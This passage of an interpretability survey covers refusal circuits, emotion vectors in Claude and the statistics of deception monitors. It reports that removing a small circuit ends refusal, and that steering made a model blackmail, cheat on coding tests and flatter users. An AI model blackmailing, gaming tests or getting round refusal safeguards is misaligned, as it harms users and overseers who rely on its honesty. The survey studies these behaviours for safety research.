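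1. They measured how much attention each head paid to the word that differed, looking from the last token of the prompt. A head that gives "bomb" 30% of its attention and "model" 5% scores 0.25. The heads with the highest average scores are the harm-detection heads.
2. They let the model answer both prompts and averaged the residual stream over each answer. Subtracting the average for helpful answers from the average for refusals gives a refusal direction *d* at each layer.
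3. They took the vector *o* that each head adds to the stream while the model is refusing, and calculated *o*·*d*. The heads with the largest values are the refusal heads.
4. They did the same for each MLP neuron. The neurons with the largest values are the safety neurons.

In the proposed circuit, detection heads respond to the harmful word, safety neurons strengthen and stabilize the signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal. To test this, Chu and colleagues ablated detection heads or safety neurons and measured how much the refusal heads still added along the refusal direction. This contribution fell steeply, and ablating the neurons reduced it more than ablating the detection heads. Ablating the same number of random parts had little effect. In a separate test, ablating a few percent of the identified parts greatly weakened most models' resistance to attacks.

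Detection heads and refusal heads might both respond to an earlier part of the network without influencing each other. To test this, the researchers copied only the detection heads' output from one run of each pair into the other. The table shows what share of the gap in the refusal heads' activity this closed.

| Model | Harmless signal copied into the harmful run | Harmful signal copied into the harmless run |
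|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

This is good evidence that detection heads influence refusal heads in five of the six models. But replacing the detection signal in a harmful prompt removed at most about a third of the gap, so most of what drives the refusal heads, and nearly all of it in Llama-3, reaches them some other way. Adding the signal to a harmless prompt had a larger effect in every model, so the detection heads come closer to being sufficient than to being necessary. These are measurements of activity inside the models, not of how many requests they refused.

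The role of the safety neurons is less certain. The ablations show that these neurons matter to the refusal heads, but not that they stabilize a signal. Chu and colleagues reason that a neuron works on one token position at a time and can't compare words, so it can't detect which word is harmful and must be processing an existing signal. But a neuron at the position of the word "bomb" could respond to that word directly. At later positions, attention has already brought in information from the rest of the prompt, so a neuron there could also respond to the harmfulness of the whole request.

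Chu and colleagues checked whether the heads respond specifically to harm, which many localization studies don't do. In three of the models, the detection heads' signal was about three to four times as strong for harmful prompts as for harmless prompts written to look harmful. Hard math problems and exam questions produced even weaker signals, so the heads aren't simply reacting to difficulty. They respond most strongly to harmful prompts, but not only to them. The refusal heads were less selective. In Llama-2, their signal was 0.235 for harmful prompts and 0.148 for plainly harmless ones.

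The selection is also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated it on random samples of 80% of their prompt pairs, the overlap between the resulting sets (the number of heads or neurons in both sets, divided by the number in either) averaged 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads and 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons. But two samples of that size share most of their prompts, so repeating the selection on entirely different prompts would be a harder test.

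The researchers also used the circuit to make models safer by permanently amplifying the detection and refusal heads, and in some models the safety neurons too. They then generated new attacks against the edited models. The average share of safe responses rose from about 43% to about 70%, while accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7%. But five of the six models also refused more harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Chu and colleagues call these increases modest, although Mistral's refusal rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. As with the transplanted MLP weights, some of the added safety probably came from a greater tendency to refuse anything that looked risky.

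### Smaller circuits and stricter tests

All these methods score parts of the model and select the highest scorers. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead searched for a whole circuit at once. They gave every attention head and MLP neuron an on-off switch, then trained the switches to divide the model into a small circuit that refuses harmful requests and a remainder that keeps the model's other abilities but no longer refuses.

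In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search found a circuit containing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.9%, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on a benchmark not used in the search. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 69.7% to 64.2%. This is the strongest evidence here that refusal depends on a small part of a model and that most other abilities don't depend on that part.

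Refusal may have many such circuits, since the switches were trained only to find some set of parts whose removal would end refusal. When Yu and colleagues limited the search to neurons, removing 0.32% of them was enough to raise the figure to 96.1%, without removing any whole heads.

Yu and colleagues have weaker evidence that a small circuit can refuse by itself. When they switched off nearly all the other heads and neurons, the Llama circuit produced no harmful answers, but this might be because a model missing so many parts produces nothing coherent. In another experiment, they attribute a low rate of successful attacks to this kind of collapse.

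*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models that handle both images and text, sets a higher standard for calling something a safety neuron. A probe first selects about a thousand candidates. The researchers then replace the activation of each candidate, and of 300 control neurons drawn from the same layers in similar proportions, with its average value. They don't set it to zero because that can give later layers an input they never normally receive and cause damage unrelated to safety. A candidate passes only if replacing its activation makes refusal less likely, the effect stands out from the controls after correcting for the number of tests, and the effect's direction matches the probe's prediction. The researchers then repeat the whole search to find backup neurons that the first set had masked. Chu and colleagues set parts to zero in their ablations,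 though their random removals partly guard against mistaking unrelated damage for an effect on safety.

Some researchers have built defenses on these location claims. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the layers most sensitive to safety to find apparently harmless training examples that would weaken a model's refusals. Removing those examples reduced the damage from later training. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, protect safety during later training by keeping safety neurons separate from the neurons a model uses for general purposes. The success of these defenses is evidence that the chosen parts carry useful information about safety, but other parts might have worked equally well. For example, freezing seven of a model's 32 layers leaves more than a fifth of them unchanged, and that alone might preserve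 some safety. A fair test would compare the result with freezing seven layers elsewhere in the model.

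## The case that concepts are directions, not places

Every head and neuron adds to the same residual stream, and later layers receive only the total. Some researchers therefore look for a direction in the stream that represents a concept. They see any head or neuron that seems important as only one of many contributors to that direction.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported one refusal direction for each chat model tested. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they largely stopped refusing them when the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token position. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers called it both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Because they removed the direction everywhere at once, that ablation can't show which layers or parts of the model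 produce it.

### Computing a direction

Researchers usually find a concept's direction by taking the average activation on texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. Chu and colleagues used this method, called a difference of means, to find their refusal direction. When researchers study many concepts, they can instead subtract the average over all of them.

Suppose a residual stream has only three numbers per token, and a researcher wants a direction for fear. The activations are invented.

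| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Frightening story 1 | (4, 1, 5) |
| Frightening story 2 | (6, 1, 7) |
| Calm story 1 | (1, 4, 2) |
| Calm story 2 | (1, 6, 4) |
| Neutral text 1 | (3, 3, 1) |
| Neutral text 2 | (3, 3, 5) |
| Neutral text 3 | (3, 3, 9) |

The frightening stories average (5, 1, 6), and all four stories together average (3, 3, 4.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives a fear vector *v* of (2, −2, 1.5).

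This vector has a flaw. Multiplying it with the activation for frightening story 1 gives 2×4 − 2×1 + 1.5×5 = 13.5. Neutral text 3 also scores 13.5, although nothing in it is frightening. The third number varies widely among the neutral texts, perhaps with sentence length, and the frightening stories happened to have high values. To remove this confound, the researcher finds the direction in which the neutral texts vary, here *u* = (0, 0, 1), and subtracts *v*'s component along it:

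*v* − (*v*·*u*)*u* = (2, −2, 0)

Frightening story 1 now scores 6, calm story 1 scores −6, and all three neutral texts score 0.

Several parts can also contribute to one direction. In the same example, if an attention head adds (1, 0, 0) to the stream and a neuron adds (0, −1, 0), each raises the fear score by 2. Neither writes the whole direction, and ablating one would leave the other's contribution in place.

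In a real model, each activation has thousands of numbers, and neutral texts vary in many ways. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) therefore removes ten components from its direction for pleasant versus unpleasant feeling.

### The emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied one of the company's own language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".

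For each emotion word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The researchers told it not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behavior, bodily sensations and thoughts. To check that the stories did this, the researchers read ten for each of thirty emotions. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average over all emotions to get one vector per emotion.

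To remove confounds, the researchers had Claude write dialogues with no emotional content. They took the main components of variation in the model's activations on these dialogues, enough to explain half the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector. Most experiments used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the vectors seemed to represent the emotion that would shape the next words.

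The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, the prompts differed only in how much Tylenol a user reported taking for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The researchers also looked for the main ways the 171 vectors differ. The direction of greatest variation corresponded to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, a vector's position along this direction correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second direction corresponded to arousal, or how intense an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. Psychologists have long used the same two dimensions to describe human emotions.

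Sofroniew and colleagues treat this result as a sanity check and suspect that a much simpler model of word meanings would show similar structure. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) supports this suspicion. Hollowell applied the method to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. But the correlation for valence was already 0.48 in the model's embedding table, which stores a fixed vector for each token and is used before any layer runs. Much of the valence structure therefore comes from the words themselves.

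Arousal had a correlation of only 0.18 in the embedding table, so the layers must compute it. Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a separate axis only in the later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions. In a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), valence correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 and arousal correlations from 0.36 to 0.67. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that language models organize emotions by valence and arousal.

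This geometry shows that a model represents how emotion words relate to each other, but not that the vectors affect what the model does.

### Steering with emotions

To test whether the vectors affect behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured the model's preferences by having it choose between every pair of 64 activities, from explaining science to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into scores using Elo, the chess rating system. The scores ranged from 521 to 2,885. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (*r* = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (*r* = −0.74).

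The researchers then added a vector while the model read half of the activities. On average, the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, a vector's correlation with preference predicted how much adding it changed the scores (*r* = 0.85).

Some of this change may come from misreading the options. The experiment used very strong vectors, half the typical length of the residual stream vector. When the researchers asked what defrauding elderly people is like, a somewhat weaker "blissful" vector made the model call it "delightful and heartwarming". At full strength, the model's answer no longer mentioned fraud. If the model fails to register the fraud, it may choose that option without having come to prefer fraud.

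The experiments on misbehavior used much weaker steering. In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version too often recognized the scenario as a test. In the reward hacking test, the model has to write code to pass tests that can't be passed honestly, and it can either say so or cheat.

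| Behavior | Toward "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Toward "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario (22% unsteered) | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on one coding task (30% unsteered) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating on seven coding tasks | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

The vectors were 5% of the stream's typical length in the first two rows and 10% in the third. Such large effects from such small changes are good evidence that the directions influence behavior.

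The effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, while reducing "nervous" made it more common. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Subtracting these vectors reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model disagreed politely, but the model with "loving" added called the paintings a gift. A developer who added "calm" to prevent blackmail might therefore get a model that is worse at correcting people.

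It is less clear that the "desperate" vector represents desperation. Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may instead represent features of its situation, such as having few options left. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from emotional stories would partly capture them. As evidence, Peiris notes that steering toward "desperate" increased cheating in the coding tests without any visible desperation in the model's reasoning.

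That argument is not decisive, because a cause can affect behavior without showing in the text. In the blackmail test, the same vector did make the model's reasoning frantic. But the alternative matters for safety, because if the model also represents its situation along directions unrelated to any of the 171 emotions, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss them. Peiris proposes checking whether the vectors respond in known episodes where a model concealed what it had done.

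### The search for a lasting emotional state

A person who has just received terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly persistent direction in the model, one that shows a character's emotion at every token even when the character is talking about something else, but did not find one.

The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current and upcoming words. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from their own, such as a user cheerfully dismissing chest pains. They compared the vectors' values at the end of the message with those at the colon just before the reply, and found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.11). The values at the colon predicted the tone of the reply better (*r* = 0.87) than the values at the end of the message did (*r* = 0.59).

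When a text described two people with different emotions and then referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the model's later layers. The model seems to retrieve the emotion when it is relevant.

The researchers then trained a new probe to find a lasting state. They generated texts in which a preamble described a character's emotion, and trained the probe to identify which of 15 emotions it was from the character's words alone. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

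| What the character did | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion | 71% |
| Hid it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Told a story about people with a different emotion | 76% |
| Discussed someone else's different emotion | 83% |

Despite these figures, the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training texts. It worked even when the character never expressed the emotion, but it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content.

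The same problem may affect the results in the table. For four of the conditions, a language model wrote the preamble and the character's words together, so the emotion could have influenced the wording. For the neutral topics, the researchers attached a preamble to an existing conversation, so the emotion could not have influenced the wording, and accuracy fell to 39%. That is still well above chance, so some trace of the preamble's emotion probably remains in the later activations.

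The researchers also looked for concealed emotions by generating dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another. The dialogues covered all 210 combinations of 15 emotions, and the researchers computed a vector for each hidden emotion. These vectors turned out to represent the act of deflecting an emotion. The anger vector was active when people said they weren't angry, and steering with such vectors generally made characters deny what they felt. The anger vector was also active while the model wrote its blackmail email in polite, professional language. But steering with these vectors had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed anyone, which would be surprising if they represented real but hidden anger.

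None of this rules out a lasting state that the researchers' methods would have missed. The model may store a character's emotion once and retrieve it through attention when needed, instead of copying it to every position. The state could also have a form that a single direction can't capture.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests monitoring the vectors for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning of misbehavior. The negative result complicates this proposal. A monitor would have to cover the whole response, because a calm reading at one token is weak evidence of calm at the next. It would also have to identify whose emotion it had detected, since the same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters.

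Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and those of the other participant in a conversation. The two sets are nearly at right angles. Neither is specific to the assistant, because the roles switch with each turn. So even within one model, "afraid" corresponds to at least two directions.

### More than one direction for refusal

Refusal also seems to involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed. Those for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to each other than to those for refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear.

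In practice, however, the directions had much the same effect. Steering with them led to a shared trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't. The researchers explain this with a common core of features that produce refusal, plus features for each category that affect how the model words the refusal.

Other researchers have described refusal as a multi-dimensional cone. If *a* and *b* are two refusal directions, the cone contains every mixture *pa* + *qb* where *p* and *q* are zero or positive. A difference of means gives only one direction in such a cone.

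The 2024 result is compatible with several overlapping directions. Suppose two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.8. Removing the first from the activations leaves only a remainder of length 0.6 from the second (because 1 − 0.8² = 0.6²), which may be too weak to trigger a refusal. Ablating one direction can then stop refusal even though both were involved.

Refusal and emotion may overlap too. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* reports that steering three smaller models along the arousal axis affected both refusal and sycophancy. It proposes that words typical of refusals lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal region, so the steering changes how likely the model is to produce them. If so, steering could change the refusal rate without changing the model's judgment of what is harmful.

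### How a direction is still a place

A direction doesn't have to belong to a single head or neuron, but researchers who report a direction still make claims about location. They choose a layer and a token position, and they assume that the concept lies along a straight line in activation space.

The choice of layer matters more for steering than for reading. In Claude, the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors correlated with the model's preferences to about the same degree at every layer tested. Steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers, so the correlations alone would not have shown which layers to steer.

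The relevant layers also differ between models. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the arrangement of the emotion vectors changed most between layers 22 and 26 of 46, then stayed nearly constant through layer 40. In the follow-up, Hollowell looked for the layer at which a vector began to favor its own emotion word among the model's possible outputs. This was typically layer 23 in the 27B models, but already the first layer in the smaller ones.

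Token positions are less precise than they seem. Hollowell examined the documents that activated each vector most strongly. They generally had the right emotional tone, but the token with the strongest activation was often a number, a punctuation mark or a word like "didn't". The peak fell on the emotion word itself in only nine of the 148 documents that contained it.

The assumption of a straight line is the hardest to check with this method, because subtracting two averages always produces a vector, however the concept is represented. Even if the model represents fear of heights and fear of failure quite differently, the result is still a single "afraid" vector.

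Different models seem to share an arrangement of the emotions. For pairs of Gemma models, Hollowell used four-fifths of the emotions to fit a linear map from one model's activation space to the other's. The map then placed a typical remaining emotion closest to its own vector in the second model. In this sense, "afraid" has a stable position relative to "scared" and "calm", even though the vectors differ from model to model.

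A direction for an emotion resembles a brain signature, but Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that they differ in consistency. Brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions, so a single consistent fear vector looks more like knowledge of the concept than like an emotion. The vectors may represent concepts, and Sofroniew and colleagues use that word for them. But the consistency comes partly from the method, which averages over 1,200 stories to produce each vector. Barrett's objection to brain signatures, that no actual episode has to match the average, therefore applies to the vectors too.

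The main advantage of a direction is that researchers can add it to a running model, whereas they have no comparable way to add a signature to a person's brain. The vectors in Claude came from short stories about subjects such as lost scholarships and noisy neighbors, yet adding them changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks. The "desperate" vector, whatever it represents, therefore affects behavior well outside the kind of text that produced it.

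## Does activity in one part show that a concept is present?

When researchers add a vector to a running model, they choose the cause and observe the effect. People using a safety monitor reason from effect to cause. They detect activity in part of a network and infer that the model is deceiving someone or has recognized a harmful request. Neuroscientists make the same kind of reverse inference when they see an active amygdala and conclude that a volunteer is afraid. The reliability of such an inference depends on what else activates the same part and how likely the concept was to be present to begin with.

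### Broca's area and language

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain imaging and admitted that nearly every paper used it, including his own. In one study, the dorsal striatum became active when people punished partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Because rewards also activate that region, the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team scanned rats and concluded from activity in the striatum that nursing pups is more rewarding than cocaine.

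As a deduction, this fails. Rain always comes with clouds, but a cloudy sky doesn't prove that it is raining. The deduction would work only if the region were specific, so that nothing except reward could activate it. Clouds are still evidence of rain, though, and Bayes' rule gives their weight:

P(state | activity) = P(activity | state) × P(state) / P(activity)

Here P(activity | state) is how often the part is active when the state is present. P(state), the prior, is how probable the state was before anyone looked at the part. P(activity) is how often the part is active overall. In Poldrack's example, it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and every rainy day is cloudy. Seeing clouds then raises the probability of rain from 20% to 1 × 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%.

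Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language. He searched the BrainMap database for activity inside a 20-millimeter cube in that area. The database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%), so activity was about 2.3 times as likely in a language comparison. Activity in the region therefore multiplies the odds of language processing by 2.3, a ratio called the Bayes factor. If those odds were 1:1 beforehand, they rise to 2.3:1, a probability of 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

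An even prior is too high here, because only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language. With a 27% prior, activity in Broca's area raises the probability of language to 45% (166 of the 365 active comparisons in the top row of the table), so someone who guessed "language" from that activity would have been wrong more often than right. Inactivity is even less informative, since it lowers the probability only from 27% to 25%.

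Activity in smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide. Broca's area, as researchers usually define it, is about as large as a 28-millimeter cube, so its Bayes factor is probably near 2. Li and Subramani found a similar effect of scale in language models, where circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific than circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks.

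The counts also depend on how BrainMap classifies experiments. Its categories, such as language, memory and attention, are coarse, and volunteers in a memory experiment may well have been reading words. Some of the 199 active comparisons in the right-hand column may have involved language, which would make the region look less selective than it is. Poldrack thought that powerful reverse inferences would require a more detailed catalog of mental processes.

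### The dispute over pain

Nine years later, in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used a much larger database to argue that activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate does indicate one process, pain. Many researchers had concluded that activity there doesn't indicate any particular process, because experiments on pain, mental control, conflicting responses and attention-grabbing events all activate the region.

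Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth, a program that had collected activation coordinates and frequent words from 10,903 published imaging papers. It calculates how strongly each word is associated with activity at each point in the brain. They compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight points along the region. "Pain" had a reliable association at seven points, "conflict" at one, and the other two at none. "Pain" also ranked first at six of the eight points among the several hundred psychological terms in the database. They concluded that, of these processes, researchers can reliably infer only pain from activity in the region.

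Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, he pointed out that the conclusion rested almost entirely on Neurosynth's results. After Lieberman and Eisenberger replied, he explained in *Still not selective* (2015) why those results couldn't support it.

Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared z-scores, which measure how confident one can be that an association isn't zero. With enough studies, even a slight association gets a high z-score. The highest score for pain in the region was almost 12, which is overwhelming evidence of some association. But a high z-score doesn't show that pain is likely when the region is active, because that also depends on how likely pain was to begin with.

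The word "pain" occurs in only about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. With that as the prior, activity at most points in the region raises the probability of pain to no more than 10%. The word "motor" occurs in about 18% of studies, and its probability in the region is well above that of pain, even though its z-scores are mostly lower. Yarkoni and his colleagues designed the Neurosynth website to give every term a prior of 50%, so that users could compare rare terms with common ones. With that prior, the probabilities for pain range from about 70% to 90%.

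Both sets of figures come from the same data. Activity that is three times as likely in pain studies as in other studies raises a 3.5% prior probability of pain to 10%, and a 50% prior to 75%. Yarkoni doubts that either prior is realistic, because nobody knows how often a given process occurs in people being scanned. But calculating the probability requires choosing a prior.

Lieberman and Eisenberger had acknowledged that the 50% prior made it impossible to take the percentages literally. In their reply, they also distinguished two meanings of "selective". The strong sense, specificity, means that only pain activates the region, which almost nobody believes. The weak sense, which they claimed to have shown, means that pain activates the region more reliably than executive control, conflict and salience do. Many other processes could also activate a region that is selective in the weak sense,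 so this kind of selectivity doesn't justify inferring pain from activity there.

Yarkoni and Poldrack then joined Wager, Atlas and other colleagues to check the result without relying on keywords. For *Pain in the ACC?*, the group read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 millimeters of one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain. Only 12% of the studies were about pain. Half were about cognition, and 20% were about social and emotional processes. The group also cited recordings from individual neurons, which show that only a small minority in the region are related to pain.

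At 12%, activity in this region doesn't show that a person is in pain, but it is still some evidence of pain. If about 3.5% of all imaging studies concern pain, activity near this point multiplies the odds that a study concerns pain by nearly 4, a larger increase than activity in Broca's area gives for language. This estimate is rough because one percentage comes from counting words and the other from reading abstracts. According to Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions*, many studies may use the word "pain" for emotional rather than physical pain, although single words work reasonably well for broad topics.

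### A defense of reverse inference

Poldrack (2013) regretted that peer reviewers had reduced his warning to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", and insisted that he had never called the practice wholly fallacious. He had tried to measure how useful it was and to find ways to improve it.

*Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (Hutzler, 2014) defends reverse inference by restricting it to a particular task. Across all of BrainMap, Broca's area was active in 8.5% of comparisons that had nothing to do with language. If volunteers in one experiment either read or stared at a cross, and staring activated the region only 2% of the time, the Bayes factor would rise from 2.3 to more than 9. An even prior would then lead to a probability of just over 90% that language was involved. But the conclusion would hold only for that experiment. In a different task, such as listening to music, the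 region could be active without language much more often.

Poldrack's 2006 paper suggests other improvements, including looking at whole networks of regions and adding evidence from behavior. In one study of moral dilemmas, researchers inferred an emotional response from activity in several regions. They also found that people took longer to approve of acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save others. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, it makes an emotional response more probable before anyone looks at the scans.

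Even a highly reliable inference may not show where a process happens. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. In predictive reverse inference, researchers treat activity as a reliable sign of a process. In functional reverse inference, they treat the activity as the mechanism that carries out the process. A rash can be a reliable sign of measles without causing the infection. Weiskopf argues that many decoding studies draw functional conclusions from evidence that supports only predictive ones.

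A deception monitor needs only a reliable sign of deception. If a developer wants to remove deception by editing the part that the monitor reads, they are making the functional claim and also need evidence from interventions.

### An alarm for deception

Suppose a company runs a deception probe on every answer its model gives. In this invented example, one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones.

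Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, or 1%. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged answers, about 9%, are therefore deceptive. The Bayes factor is 95, far above the usual threshold for strong evidence, but most flagged answers are still honest because deception is so rare.

Better detection barely increases the share of alarms that are correct, which would still be only 9% if the probe caught every deceptive answer. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% helps far more, raising that share to about 49%. This can be worthwhile even if the probe then misses more deceptive answers. With a stricter threshold that catches only 60% of them but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 38% of alarms are correct, although the probe misses 40 deceptive answers instead of 5.

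The prior probability matters as much here as it did in the dispute over pain. The table shows how often an alarm is correct if the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers.

| Share of answers that are deceptive | False alarms on 1% of honest answers | False alarms on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |

If a researcher tested the probe on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, 99% of its alarms would be correct. In the company's ordinary traffic, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false, even with the same error rates.

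Whether that matters depends on what the company does with flagged answers. If it blocks them all, it blocks about ten honest answers for each deceptive one. If it sends them to human reviewers, they can find 95 of the 100 deceptive answers by reading 1,094 answers instead of 100,000. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only about one unflagged answer in 20,000 is deceptive.

A second probe could help too. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first probe's, an alarm from both would be right about 90% of the time. But two probes trained on similar examples are likely to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the second adds no information.

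These figures assume that the error rates from testing hold in ordinary use, which may not be true. A probe trained on honest and dishonest statements might also respond to fiction about liars, much as Claude's emotion vectors respond to the emotions of fictional characters. If 2% of the company's traffic is such fiction and the probe flags half of it, that alone produces false alarms on 1% of all answers. A test set without fiction would not have revealed these false alarms. New forms of deception could also lower the hit rate, because the probe may have learned features specific to the lies in its training examples.

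### What the active parts respond to

A monitor's error rates depend on what the monitored part of the network responds to, and the method used to select that part can leave this unclear. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, looked for small groups of attention heads that carry a concept. To find the heads for the concept of safety, they computed a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless prompts, measured how closely each head's output pointed in that direction, and called the top ten heads the "safety module". In Llama-2-7b-chat, most of the ten were between layers 11 and 18.

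Su and colleagues amplified these heads and asked the model for a tutorial on making a bomb. The model repeated "safety" over and over, mixed with the fragments "saf" and "cert". They take this as evidence that they had isolated the heads that represent the concept. They also think it shows a spurious correlation in the model between the abstract concept and the word.

The prompts the researchers used to compute the direction did not directly include the word "safety", so the heads were not simply repeating it. But the researchers had selected heads whose output already pointed in that direction, and amplifying those heads adds much more of the same vector to the residual stream. In another model, amplifying a module for San Francisco made the model repeat "San Francisco". Such repetition mainly shows which words the vector promotes.

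The word "safety" can apply both to refusing a harmful request and to advertising bicycle helmets. If the heads respond to safety as a topic, they will be active for many harmless requests, and a monitor that used their activity to detect harm would raise false alarms. A researcher could check this by comparing their activity on harmless questions about helmets with their activity on harmful requests unrelated to safety equipment or rules.

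A similar doubt affects a claim about language. Neuroscientists locate the human language network by comparing brain scans of people reading sentences and people reading lists of non-words. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this contrast to language models and selected the neurons whose activity differed most significantly. These neurons predicted activity in human brains better than random neurons did, and setting them to zero damaged the models' performance. The researchers concluded that they had found a language network.

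Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another explanation. Some neurons in language models are outliers, with activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. Suppose an ordinary neuron averages 1 on sentences and 0.5 on non-words, while an outlier averages 20 and 18. The outlier has the larger difference, 2 versus 0.5, even though its activity falls by only a tenth and the ordinary neuron's falls by half. Models also depend so heavily on their outliers that storing these neurons' values less precisely can ruin performance. Damage from setting them to zero would therefore not be evidence that they are specialized for language.

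This explanation is plausible but unproven. A statistical test that divides each difference by the neuron's usual variation gives an outlier no advantage for its size, because the difference and the variation grow together. The direct test is whether the selected neurons are outliers, and whether ablating equally large neurons chosen without regard to language does as much damage.

Hanna and colleagues also looked for a language network by identifying the set of connections, or circuit, responsible for each of ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Five of the tasks test grammar and word use, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation, such as naming a country's capital. Each circuit had to recover at least 85% of the model's performance on its task.

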